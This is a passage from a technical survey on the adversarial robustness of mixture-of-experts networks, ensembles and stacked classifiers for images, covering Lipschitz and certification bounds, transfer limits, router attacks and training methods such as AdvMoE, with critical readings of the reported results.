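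Their own theorem makes two strong assumptions. Every expert is a linear model fitted by least squares, and the assignment of inputs to experts is fixed in advance. Let $w^*$ be the coefficients of a single linear model fitted to all the data $(X, y)$, and $w_i^*$ those of expert $i$, fitted only to its own share $(X_i, y_i)$. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its coefficient vector. The theorem states that

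$$\|w^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\, \|w_i^*\| - \epsilon_1 \|X^\top y\| - \epsilon_2 \sum_{j \ne i} \|X_j^\top y_j\| \,\Big]_+^2 ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The quantities $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure how far the data depart from an ideal arrangement in which each expert's inputs occupy directions at right angles to everyone else's. In that ideal case both are zero, and if the $m$ experts have equal constants, each constant is smaller than the single model's by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. With four experts it is half as large.

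The gain comes from each expert having a shorter coefficient vector than a single model that fits all the data. For example, if one expert fits the input (1, 0) to the target 3 and another fits (0, 1) to the target 4, their coefficient vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 4), with lengths 3 and 4. A single model that fits both points has the coefficient vector (3, 4), with length 5.

The advantage can reverse when the groups of data overlap. If one expert fits the input 1 to the target 1, and another fits −1 to the target 1, their slopes are 1 and −1, while a single least-squares line through the origin has slope 0. Puigcerver and colleagues give this kind of case as one where separate experts are less smooth. But the single model's low Lipschitz constant is of no use here, because the model outputs 0 for both inputs and fits neither target.

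Fixing the assignment also removes the routing term, the part of the gradient that a gate adds. In a second theorem, which does not require right angles, the experts have smaller constants than the single model if the relationships they learn differ enough. However, experts that have learned different relationships may also disagree more at the routing boundary.

Puigcerver and colleagues then tested trained networks. They started with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each as a "token". They replaced every second feedforward layer with 32 experts, and the gate selected two of them for each token. They trained this model and two ordinary transformers on a private Google image collection, then fine-tuned all three on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

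| Network | Total parameters (millions) | Parameters used per token (millions) | Computation per image (billions of operations) | ImageNet error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 102 | 102 | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| Mixture with 32 experts | 981 | 131 | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| Larger ordinary transformer | 194 | 194 | 17.9 | 17.2% |

Under PGD, the mixture made fewer errors than the smaller transformer across a wide range of $l_\infty$ limits, and the larger transformer roughly matched the mixture. The mixture's advantage over the smaller transformer held when the researchers trained both adversarially, and also under a stronger, self-adjusting version of PGD. They describe the mixture as more robust than ordinary networks that use the same amount of computation. However, the mixture used 39% more computation than the smaller transformer, and the larger transformer used 44% more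 than the mixture, so the test did not include a baseline with an equal amount of computation.

The number of experts mattered less than we would expect from the argument about parameters. On the private collection, robustness improved up to 16 experts and then levelled off. On ImageNet, all mixtures with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, although their total size ranged from 187 to 981 million parameters.

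In the first layer with experts, PGD changed close to 20% of the routing selections and its self-adjusting version changed about 50%, yet the mixture kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that the experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs, which by the gradient formula would keep the routing term small. Attacking the load-balancing losses along with the classification gave the attacker no significant benefit. These results don't show that experts specialising in different attack types would be as robust, because such experts are meant to respond differently to the same input. If they do, changing half the selections could do much more harm.

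### Stacks and averages

A stack has no gate, so its stability depends on how strongly the meta-learner amplifies changes in the base learners' outputs. Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, derive a simple bound. If the input moves by a distance $d$, learner $i$'s output moves by at most $L_i d$, where $L_i$ is its Lipschitz constant. All $m$ outputs together, treated as one long vector, move by at most $d\sqrt{\sum_i L_i^2}$. The meta-learner multiplies this by at most its own constant, so

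$$L_{\text{stack}} \le L_{\text{meta}} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i L_i^2}, \qquad L_{\text{average}} \le \textstyle\sum_i w_i L_i ,$$

where the second bound is for an average with positive weights $w_i$. To bring a stack's bound below that of its smoothest base learner, the builder needs $L_{\text{meta}} \le L_{\min} / \sqrt{\sum_i L_i^2}$. For $m$ equally smooth learners this is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.58 for three.

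The logistic meta-learner in the earlier three-specialist example, with a weight of 2 on each score, fails this condition. The maximum slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4, so the meta-learner's constant is $\tfrac14\sqrt{2^2+2^2+2^2} = 0.87$. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, it is 1.06. A plain average of three scores has a constant of 0.58.

The condition is only a rough guide to robustness, however. Halving all of a classifier's outputs halves its Lipschitz constant, but it also halves the top label's lead over the runner-up, so the same attacks succeed. Comparing Lipschitz constants is meaningful only if the leads are similar.

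Tholeti and Kalyani tested the idea with three convolutional networks of different depths on the MNIST handwritten digits and three more on CIFAR-10. They did not use adversarial training. They estimated each system's Lipschitz constant near the test images, since the constant over all possible inputs can be far higher. They then attacked each system using PGD with an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.01.

| System | MNIST: constant | MNIST: accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy under PGD |
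|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust base learner | 2.5 | 87.4% | 18.5 | 12.5% |
| Average, more weight on smoother learners | 3.9 | 86.5% | 8.3 | 13.5% |
| Stack that meets the condition | 3.3 | 94.5% | 7.2 | 13.8% |
| Stack that breaks the condition | 9.7 | 79.3% | 12.5 | 12.7% |

On MNIST the condition separates a good stack from a poor one, though under a very weak attack. The attack's limit was one-thirtieth of the 0.3 that Tramèr and Boneh use on the same digits. Smoothness does not fully explain the results, because the better stack was more robust than the best single network despite having a higher constant. On CIFAR-10 the gain has no practical value, because no system under attack did much better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

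The CIFAR-10 average has a constant of 8.3, less than half that of any of its members, which ranged from 16.9 to 18.6. An average can be smoother than all its members if their outputs change fastest in different directions, because averaging then partly cancels the changes. Tholeti and Kalyani state that an average can at best match its smoothest member, but this is true only of their upper bound.

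### Certificates for ensembles

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, make this cancellation the centre of their theory. For an input that the ensemble labels correctly, take any wrong label, and let $M$ be the true label's lead over it, averaged over the base learners with their ensemble weights. Let $G$ be the length of the gradient of this average lead. Finally, let $\beta$ limit how quickly the learners' gradients themselves change from place to place. No $l_2$ change smaller than $r$ can alter the ensemble's label if, for every wrong label,

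$$G \le \frac{M}{r} - \beta r .$$

Over a distance $r$, the lead can shrink by about $Gr$, plus at most $\beta r^2$ because the gradient may steepen along the way. The label is therefore safe if $M$ is at least $Gr + \beta r^2$. Yang and colleagues also prove a necessary condition, that $M$ is at least $Gr - \beta r^2$. The theorem does not settle cases between these two bounds, and the gap widens as $\beta$ grows.

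If two learners each have a lead of 0.4 and a gradient of length 1, with $\beta = 0$, the ensemble's safe radius depends on the angle between their gradients. When the gradients point the same way, $G$ is 1 and the radius is 0.4. When they are at right angles, their average has a length of 0.71 and the radius grows to 0.57. Networks with the same architecture, trained the same way on the same data, may have similar gradients, in which case combining them increases the radius little.

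The outputs of ordinary networks change too abruptly for the condition to give useful radii. Yang and colleagues therefore use *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label appears with probability $p$, no $l_2$ change smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can overturn that label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.42 when $p = 0.8$ and 0.64 when $p = 0.9$.

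Training also includes two penalties, one for gradients that reinforce each other and one for small confidence margins. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each system labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the given value. All the networks in the table had adversarial training suited to smoothing.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
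| One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three, trained with the penalties | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Plain averaging added between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues call marginal. But *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) reports that averaging yields much larger radii than testing one model on more noisy copies. Averaging makes the predictions on noisy copies less erratic, which raises $p$. On ImageNet, the ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained with the penalties did better than a single network at a radius of 2 (30.4% against 27.0%) but worse at a radius of 0 (49.8% against 54.6%).

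They also analysed a rule that uses only the prediction of the learner with the largest lead, which makes it a sort of untrained gate. This rule is more robust than averaging when attacks transfer easily between the learners, and less robust otherwise.

Voting permits simpler certificates. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) explains that, under majority voting, it is enough to certify more than half of the members individually. If the system accepts only unanimous answers, one certified member is enough, because an attack has to fool every member with the same input. Both methods underestimate robustness, since members may fail on different inputs. If three members each specialise in a different attack type, they cannot get a majority certificate against an attack that only one of them withstands. Under the unanimity rule, that one member prevents a wrong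 label, but the system then rejects the input.

### Limits on transfer

Gradients that point in different directions should also make it harder for one attack to fool several learners. *TRS* (2021) provides upper and lower bounds on this transfer. It counts an attack as transferring when two models both label the original input correctly and both give the attacker's chosen wrong label after the change. The attacker may make $l_2$ changes of up to $\varepsilon$. For two models $F$ and $G$, the probability of transfer is at most

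$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on a clean input. $B$ limits the length of the loss gradients and $\beta$ limits how quickly they change. $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for right angles to 1 for the same direction.

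The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment any single direction can have with both. When the gradients are at right angles, it is 0.71. A joint attack is then less efficient but still possible, because an attacker who moves in the direction halfway between the gradients keeps 71% of the slope against each model.

Smoothness can matter more than the angle between the models' gradients. Suppose both average losses are 0.05, $\ell_{\min}$ is 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the bound is 13% for parallel gradients and 11% for gradients at right angles. Increasing $\beta$ to 4 raises the right-angle bound to 68%, and the theorem no longer gives a bound for parallel gradients. Because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, two models whose gradients change quickly may have unrelated gradients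 at the original image and still make the same mistake a short distance away.

The experiments in *TRS* bear this out. They compare CIFAR-10 ensembles trained with different penalties, against $l_\infty$ attacks:

| Penalty during training | FGSM, limit 0.02 | PGD, limit 0.01 | PGD, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, and gradient length at each training image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
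| Similarity, and the greatest gradient length near each image | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients did best under the one-step attack, FGSM, but failed completely under PGD. A builder who tested only with FGSM would have picked the worst of the three. Even the best of them is not very robust by the standards of adversarial training. A single network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against $l_\infty$ noise was 71.0% accurate at a limit of 4/255 (0.016), although the two studies used different networks and test procedures.

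### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh call two types *mutually exclusive perturbations* if no classifier can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over both. They prove that $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ noise are mutually exclusive in a simple artificial task.

In this task the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label most of the time. A large number $d$ of weak features are each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ shrinks as $d$ grows. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each one is almost pure noise, but their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

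An $l_\infty$ attacker with a limit of $2\eta = 0.06$ can change $x_0$ by only 0.06, but shifting every weak feature by that amount moves their sum by 600, from +300 to −300. An $l_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but that is just enough to flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ therefore withstands the $l_\infty$ attack but not the $l_1$ attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the sum.

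A gate cannot solve this by sending each input to the right one of these two classifiers, because the two attacks can produce identical inputs. If $l_\infty$ noise reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, $x_0$ indicates +1 and the sum indicates −1. If $l_1$ noise flips $x_0$ in an input labelled −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that is right about one of these is wrong about the other, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%. The theorem holds for every classifier, including any mixture or stack. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for $l_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

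Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complex than this task. On photographs, some attacks leave traces that a gate could use. When their attack rotates or shifts a CIFAR-10 image, it fills the exposed corners and edges with black pixels. They describe a hand-made router that sends images with black borders to a specialist in rotations and all others to a specialist in $l_\infty$ noise. Judging by the two specialists' scores, the router's average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the better of two generalists trained on both. Routing should therefore beat a generalist on average here, but its union accuracy could still be lower if the two specialists fail on different images.

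An attacker can also mix known attack types. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with weaker $l_\infty$ noise, splitting a single perturbation budget between them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks had a union accuracy of 65.7%, but its accuracy against the mixtures was 56.0%. On MNIST the drop was from 83.8% to 62.6%. Such mixtures are a problem for a router that has to pick one specialist, since neither specialist has trained on them.

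### Learning without knowing the attack

Is a guarantee possible if nobody tells the learner what the attacker may do? Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, show that it is, but only if the learner has some form of access to the attack. They examine three:

- A perfect attack oracle takes any classifier and labelled example, and either returns a change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. With such an oracle, the learner can become robust to the whole set of allowed changes without having a description of it.
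- An imperfect attacker, such as PGD, may miss changes that would work. The learner then gets a guarantee only against that attacker, and only if the attacker never adapts.
- A live attacker keeps trying to fool the classifier in use. The learner sees each successful attack with its true label and updates. The guarantee limits the total number of successes.

Montasser and colleagues prove that robust learning with a perfect oracle is possible exactly when the set of classifiers under consideration has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This dimension is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner. For example, a learner might start with 1,024 candidate classifiers, one of which is right on every input and every allowed change. It answers with the majority vote of the remaining candidates, then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake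 removes at least half of them, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

None of the three guarantees covers a held-out attack. The oracle must already contain the new attack type, and a builder who wants protection from several types must supply an oracle for each. Perfect oracles are also generally infeasible to compute. If the attacker changes after training, the guarantee for the imperfect attacker no longer applies, as Montasser and colleagues acknowledge. The live version handles unexpected attacks, but it learns from attacks that have already succeeded. Montasser and colleagues contrast their approach with classifiers that may decline to answer. Those can keep a low error rate on arbitrary test inputs, but may decline most of the adversarial ones.

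Dai (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, takes a different route. The builder trains against a "source" threat model, and the attacker uses a stronger "target" threat model that the builder does not know. The resulting bound on the loss of robustness depends on the *variation* of the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an input into internal features $\phi(x)$. For a set $S(x)$ of allowed changes to $x$,

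$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in S(x)} \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\| .$$

Variation is low if a network's features hardly change under any perturbation in the attacker's set. Dai adds a penalty on variation to adversarial training and reports better accuracy on unforeseen attacks. But training can lower variation only over the source set, so the penalty helps only if features that are stable under the known attack are also fairly stable under the new one. For example, low variation under faint noise gives no protection against warping if the features change completely when the picture is warped. In a mixture with experts inside the feature extractor, every switch between dissimilar experts adds to the variation.

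### How good a router must be

Since no theorem settles whether specialists beat a generalist on a new attack, it helps to work out what a router would have to achieve. Suppose two specialists misclassify 20% and 80% of inputs under the new attack, and a generalist misclassifies 40%. If the router sends a share $q$ of the inputs to the better specialist, the system's error rate is

$$0.2q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 - 0.6q .$$

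This is below 0.4 only if $q$ is more than two thirds. A router that has learned nothing about the attack and splits the inputs evenly has an error rate of 50%, ten percentage points higher than the generalist's, even though one of its specialists has half the generalist's error rate. To beat a generalist with an error rate of 30%, the router would need to send more than five sixths of the inputs to the better specialist.

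The calculation assumes that each specialist's error rate is the same on the inputs it receives as on all inputs. Real routing can be better or worse than that. Take 100 attacked inputs and suppose the weaker specialist is right on exactly the 20 that the stronger one gets wrong. The router sends 80 inputs to the stronger specialist in each of these cases:

| How the router chooses the 80 | Errors out of 100 |
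|---|---|
| It picks the 80 that the stronger specialist gets right | 0 |
| It picks at random | 32 on average |
| It includes all 20 that the stronger specialist gets wrong | 40 |

The share of inputs a router sends to the better specialist is not enough to judge the router. A router with a share below two thirds could still beat the generalist if the specialists' errors overlapped little and the router matched inputs to the specialist that suited them.

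An attacker who can influence the routing will push it towards the bottom row or beyond. Suppose the router would normally send 90% of the inputs to the better specialist, for an error rate of 26%. If the attacker can redirect a little over a quarter of those inputs, chosen at random, the better specialist's share falls to two thirds and the mixture no longer beats the generalist. If the attacker can redirect every input, the error rate is 80%. An attacker who can choose the specialist separately for each input does at least as well, because an attack then succeeds whenever at least one specialist is wrong. In the 100-input example, every attack would succeed.

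### Which results cover only known perturbations

Guarantees based on distance, like adversarial training, cover only a set of changes fixed in advance. Shifting an image by a few pixels can take it far outside a small certified $l_2$ radius, although a person sees little difference. *TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer for more general attacks, which guarantees that some transfer will occur but does not limit how much.

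| Result | Attacks it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother experts (Puigcerver and colleagues) | Known: small changes in $l_2$ distance | Linear experts, fixed routing and data in well-separated groups |
| Bounds for stacks and averages (Tholeti and Kalyani) | Known: small changes in a chosen norm | Lipschitz constants for the base learners and the meta-learner |
| Ensemble certificates (Yang and colleagues) | Known: $l_2$ changes within a preset radius | Smooth base learners, in practice through added noise |
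| Upper bounds on transfer (*TRS*) | Known: small $l_2$ changes | Smooth models with limited gradients |
| Mutually exclusive perturbations (Tramèr and Boneh) | Known: two named types | A simple artificial distribution of data |
| Learning with unknown perturbation sets (Montasser and colleagues) | Not described in advance | Access to an attack oracle or to the attacker |
| Bound through feature variation (Dai) | Unknown, stronger than the training attack | Features that stay stable under the new attack |

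## Image experiments with attack types used in training

Most image experiments on mixtures of experts attack the trained system with the same kind of perturbation used in training, usually $l_\infty$ noise up to the same limit. A good score in such a test is no evidence about new types of attack. A poor score is more informative, because if a gate sends images to the wrong expert under familiar noise, there is little reason to expect it to do better under a new attack.

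### Training routers and experts in turn

In 2023, *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced AdvMoE, a method for training convolutional networks that have a router in each mixture layer. Each expert is a fixed subset of a layer's channels, which are the separate feature maps the layer computes. By default, each layer has two experts, each with half of the channels. The router picks one expert in each layer, and the choices across layers form a path through the network.

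Ordinary adversarial training worked poorly on these mixtures. The researchers converted ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, into such a mixture and trained it on CIFAR-10 with an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255. It reached 45.6% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, while an ordinary network the size of a single path reached 48.1% after the same training. The mixture had lower robust accuracy than the ordinary network in all twelve combinations of dataset and architecture that they tried.

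To find the cause, the researchers adversarially trained only the routers and kept the experts from ordinary training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.6%. About 76% of the attacks on this network failed to change the routing, but more than half of those still produced a wrong label, so the path the router selected was often vulnerable itself. When the researchers then adversarially trained the experts as well, accuracy improved further, but the routing became easier to change. The routers had been trained to work with the old experts and did not automatically stay robust with the new ones.

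AdvMoE therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the experts fixed, generate PGD attacks on the current system, and update the routers.
2. Keep the routers fixed, generate new attacks on a different batch of images, and update the experts.

This raised the mixture's robust accuracy from 45.6% to 51.8% but roughly doubled the training computation. On ImageNet, a transformer mixture trained with the same method reached 45.9% robust accuracy, compared with 44.6% under the training recipe of Puigcerver and colleagues.

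### Whether the router or the experts are weaker

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tried to attack the two parts separately. Their CIFAR-10 mixture has four complete ResNet-18 networks as experts and a router that selects one per image. An attack on the experts looks for a change $\delta$ that causes errors in

$$\sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x+\delta),$$

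where the gate's weights $g_i$ still come from the clean image. An attack on the router does the opposite and looks for errors in

$$\sum_i g_i(x+\delta)\, f_i(x).$$

In both cases, the researchers then give the altered image to the complete system and measure its accuracy. The table shows the results at a limit of 8/255. The "expert loss" is a training method the researchers developed, which the next subsection explains.

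| Training | Attack method | No attack | Attack on whole system | Attack on experts | Attack on router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 92.1% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial with expert loss | PGD | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |
| Adversarial with expert loss | AutoAttack | 75.9% | 54.4% | 57.9% | 54.8% |

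Zhang and colleagues conclude from the results for ordinary training that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, and attribute this to the experts' greater complexity.

The same results show that the attack on the whole system was much weaker than it could have been. All three attacks choose from the same set of allowed changes, and the complete system labels the attacked images in each case. A perfect attack on the whole system would therefore leave at most 3.1% accuracy, because it could use the images from the expert attack. PGD on the whole system left 52.5%, so a reader who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate the robustness of an undefended network.

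Top-1 selection probably accounts for some of this, since PGD gets no gradient from a hard choice between experts. Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that replaces the hard choice with a weighted average of all the experts, so that gradients pass through the gate. It lowered the undefended mixture's accuracy to 46.0%, still far above 3.1%. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 69.1% to 69.0% with the expert loss. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat the lowest of the three measures as the worst case, but this is still only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

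The router measure is harder to interpret because the experts also receive the altered image. An error may come from the router choosing the wrong expert or from noise that happens to disturb the chosen expert. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a mixture trained with the expert loss was 68.5% accurate on clean images and 81.3% accurate under the router attack. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the second figure should be treated with caution.

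On CIFAR-10, the ranking also changes with training. Once the expert loss has made the experts more robust, the router attack does slightly more damage than the expert attack. It is fair to say that experts are weaker than routers in undefended mixtures, which fits the AdvMoE experiment in which hardening the routers left many errors in place, but this is not true of mixtures in general. An attacker can also target both parts at once, and *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that a joint attack does considerably more harm.

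### Equal expert shares and stable routing

Narayan and Patel (2026) claim that routing is stable under attack in *FaceMoE*, a transformer that recognises faces in low-resolution images. Its mixture layers have three experts, and the router sends each image patch to two of them. Under FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD with momentum, each expert still handled between 32.6% and 34.6% of the load. The share of faces that the system identified at the first guess fell from 76.2% to 73.4% under PGD and by less under the other two attacks.

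The experts' shares can stay nearly equal however much an attack reroutes the patches. Suppose an image set has 300 patches, and the router sends 100 to experts A and B, 100 to B and C, and 100 to C and A. An attack then moves the first group to B and C, the second to C and A, and the third to A and B. Every patch has lost one of its two experts, yet each expert still handles 200 patches. Narayan and Patel also trained the router with a load-balancing loss, which itself pushes the totals towards equality.

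A proper test would compare the selections patch by patch. If $K_t(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router selects for patch $t$, the average overlap over $T$ patches is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|K_t(x) \cap K_t(x+\delta)|}{k}.$$

It equals 1 if nothing changes. In the example it is 0.5, the lowest possible value when the router picks two experts out of three. Puigcerver and colleagues did count individual selections, and found large changes in routing that the expert totals alone might not have shown.

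FaceMoE's accuracy under attack doesn't show whether the attacks changed the routing either. When Narayan and Patel assigned experts at random, first-guess accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so a lot of rerouting could have little effect on accuracy. Switching experts in another test lowered it by 6.5 points, which makes wholesale rerouting less likely. But the attacks may have been mild. The paper does not give their strength, and they lowered accuracy by less than three points, which is surprisingly little for a network without adversarial training.

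### A loss for the next expert, and a dual model

The expert loss of Zhang and colleagues is a response to instability during training. With ordinary adversarial training, their mixture's clean accuracy suddenly dropped by over 20 points between the 80th and 90th passes through the data, and its robust accuracy by over 10. They trace this to the router switching to an expert that had received too little adversarial training. Their loss therefore also trains the expert that the router ranks second:

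$$L = \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \beta\, \ell_{\text{KL}}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\, f_2(x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss of the mixture $F$ on the attacked image. In the second term, $f_2$ is the second-ranked expert, and $\ell_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its predicted probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean image. (In an appendix, the paper writes this penalty as a sum over all the experts, so it is not entirely clear which version produced which result.)

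Raising the weight $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 64.1% to 69.1% but reduced clean accuracy from 81.7% to 77.8%. At $\beta = 9$, every accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. An expert can satisfy the penalty perfectly by giving the same output for every image.

With $\beta = 6$, the mixture reached 54.4% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues got 44.2% with AdvMoE on the same type of mixture, so the expert loss is a substantial improvement within this design. Whether the improvement would carry over to a new attack depends partly on which expert the router chooses. If the noise used in training changes that choice, the image probably goes to the second-ranked expert, but fog or warping might send it to the third or fourth.

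To recover clean accuracy, they then combine a standard mixture $F_S$ with a robust mixture $F_R$:

$$F_D(x) = (1-\alpha)\,F_S(x) + \alpha\,F_R(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Two theorems give distances within which the label cannot change. For the robust mixture alone, the stated radius is

$$\varepsilon = \min_{k\ne y} \frac{F_R^{(y)}(x) - F_R^{(k)}(x)}{\sum_i \big(r_i M_i + g_i(x) L_i\big)} .$$

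The numerator is the lead of the true label $y$ over another label $k$. In the denominator, $r_i$ bounds how fast the gate's weight for expert $i$ can change, $M_i \le 1$ is the highest probability the expert can give the true label, and $L_i$ bounds how fast that probability can change.

This radius is too large, because the formula accounts for how fast the true label's probability can fall but not how fast another label's can rise. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each can change at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, the formula gives a radius of 0.6, but both probabilities can reach 0.5 at a distance of 0.3.

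The theorem for the dual model counts both changes:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{k\ne y} \frac{\alpha\big(F_R^{(y)}(x) - F_R^{(k)}(x)\big) + \alpha - 1}{\alpha \sum_i \big(2r_i + g_i(x)(L_i^{(y)} + L_i^{(k)})\big)} .$$

The guarantee assumes only that the standard mixture outputs probabilities. At worst, that mixture gives a wrong label a lead of 1, which is weighted by $1-\alpha$. The robust mixture must therefore give the correct label a lead of at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.25 when $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.43 when $\alpha = 0.7$. When $\alpha = 0.5$, the required lead is 1, so the guarantee has no practical use. Both theorems also assume that the gate's weights change gradually, which is not true of the top-1 routers in the experiments because they switch abruptly between experts.

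When the dual model's standard and robust mixtures were trained separately, with $\alpha = 0.7$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.8% on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues then trained the two together, alternating an adversarial step for the robust mixture with a step on clean images for both. This raised the figures to 92.3% and 54.6%. But when AutoAttack targeted only the standard mixture, accuracy was 45.6% after joint training and 14.3% after separate training. These lower figures are the ones to compare, because an attacker can use whichever attack works better.

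### Where to put a mixture layer

Zhang and colleagues used whole networks as the experts in their mixtures. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and colleagues instead changed one part of a network at a time, using ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained with 7-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD and a self-adjusting version of PGD.

In ResNet-18, replacing only the last block of layers with a set of four experts worked best. Replacing the last two blocks gave no consistent gain over this and sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Whole blocks made better experts than single convolutional layers, and running two experts per image usually worked better than running one. The position and number of the mixture layers mattered more than the type of gate or balancing loss. Without adversarial training, the mixture layers added little or no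 robustness.

With adversarial training, adding experts improved robustness up to about eight. Beyond that, robustness declined, possibly because each expert saw too few images.

Routing collapse complicates the comparison with an ordinary network. Some single experts from the collapsed networks beat an ordinary ResNet-18, and size at test time cannot explain this because a network with one fixed expert has the same architecture. However, the gain of up to 7.5 percentage points is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of up to 32 experts as measured on the test images. The paper gives no perturbation limit, so its accuracies are not comparable with those of other studies.

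*ReMoE* puts mixture layers into transformers and divides the work among experts by image region. It argues that adversarial noise is often local, but that a transformer's attention mechanism spreads the effects across the whole image. The router therefore uses each patch's pattern of attention to choose experts for it. During adversarial training, *ReMoE* also aligns the attention that regions receive in clean and attacked images. The abstract reports substantially better robustness with little overhead, but gives no figures. The assumption about locality matters for new attacks because some, such as a shift in all the colours of a picture, affect every region at once, and there is no obvious reason why regional experts would help against them.

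### Mixtures of whole networks

The driving-scene study by Pavlitska and colleagues used no adversarial training, so it tests whether a gate alone makes a system robust. The gate added little robustness. Under ten-step PGD with an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.05, every system scored 2.8 or less on the 100-point overlap scale, compared with up to 50.9 on clean images. The best mixture scored 2.8 and the better of the two comparable ensembles scored 1.3, both too low for use in a car.

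The study also attacked each system with one noise pattern shared by all images. The single network trained on both kinds of road beat every mixture. It scored 3.6 with one architecture, compared with 3.4 for the best of the four mixtures, and 6.0 with the other, compared with 4.5. The paper's conclusion that mixtures are usually more robust relies partly on percentage drops, which can be misleading. For one architecture, the highway expert had the smallest drop under FGSM, at 67%, but it had scored only 20.5 before the attack.

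*Divided We Fall* comes closer to a mixture of specialists in attack types. It starts with nine ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean images, four on FGSM and four on PGD. The strength of FGSM varies at random from 0.01 to 0.09, and PGD runs for 10 to 50 steps with a limit of 8/255. A soft gate weights all nine experts, and the gate and experts are then trained together on batches of equal parts clean, FGSM and PGD images. Every expert eventually sees all three kinds of image, and the paper does not report whether the gate still favours the FGSM experts on FGSM images.

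On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 91.2% accurate on clean images and 64.2% accurate under 100-step PGD with three restarts. A single ResNet-18 trained against PGD scored 88.0% and 58.1%. The attack correctly passed gradients through the gate as well as the experts, and soft gating has no discrete choices to block them.

Even so, there are good reasons to distrust the PGD figures:

- An undefended ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 37% under the same attack. In the AdvMoE study, an undefended mixture on the same dataset fell to 0%.
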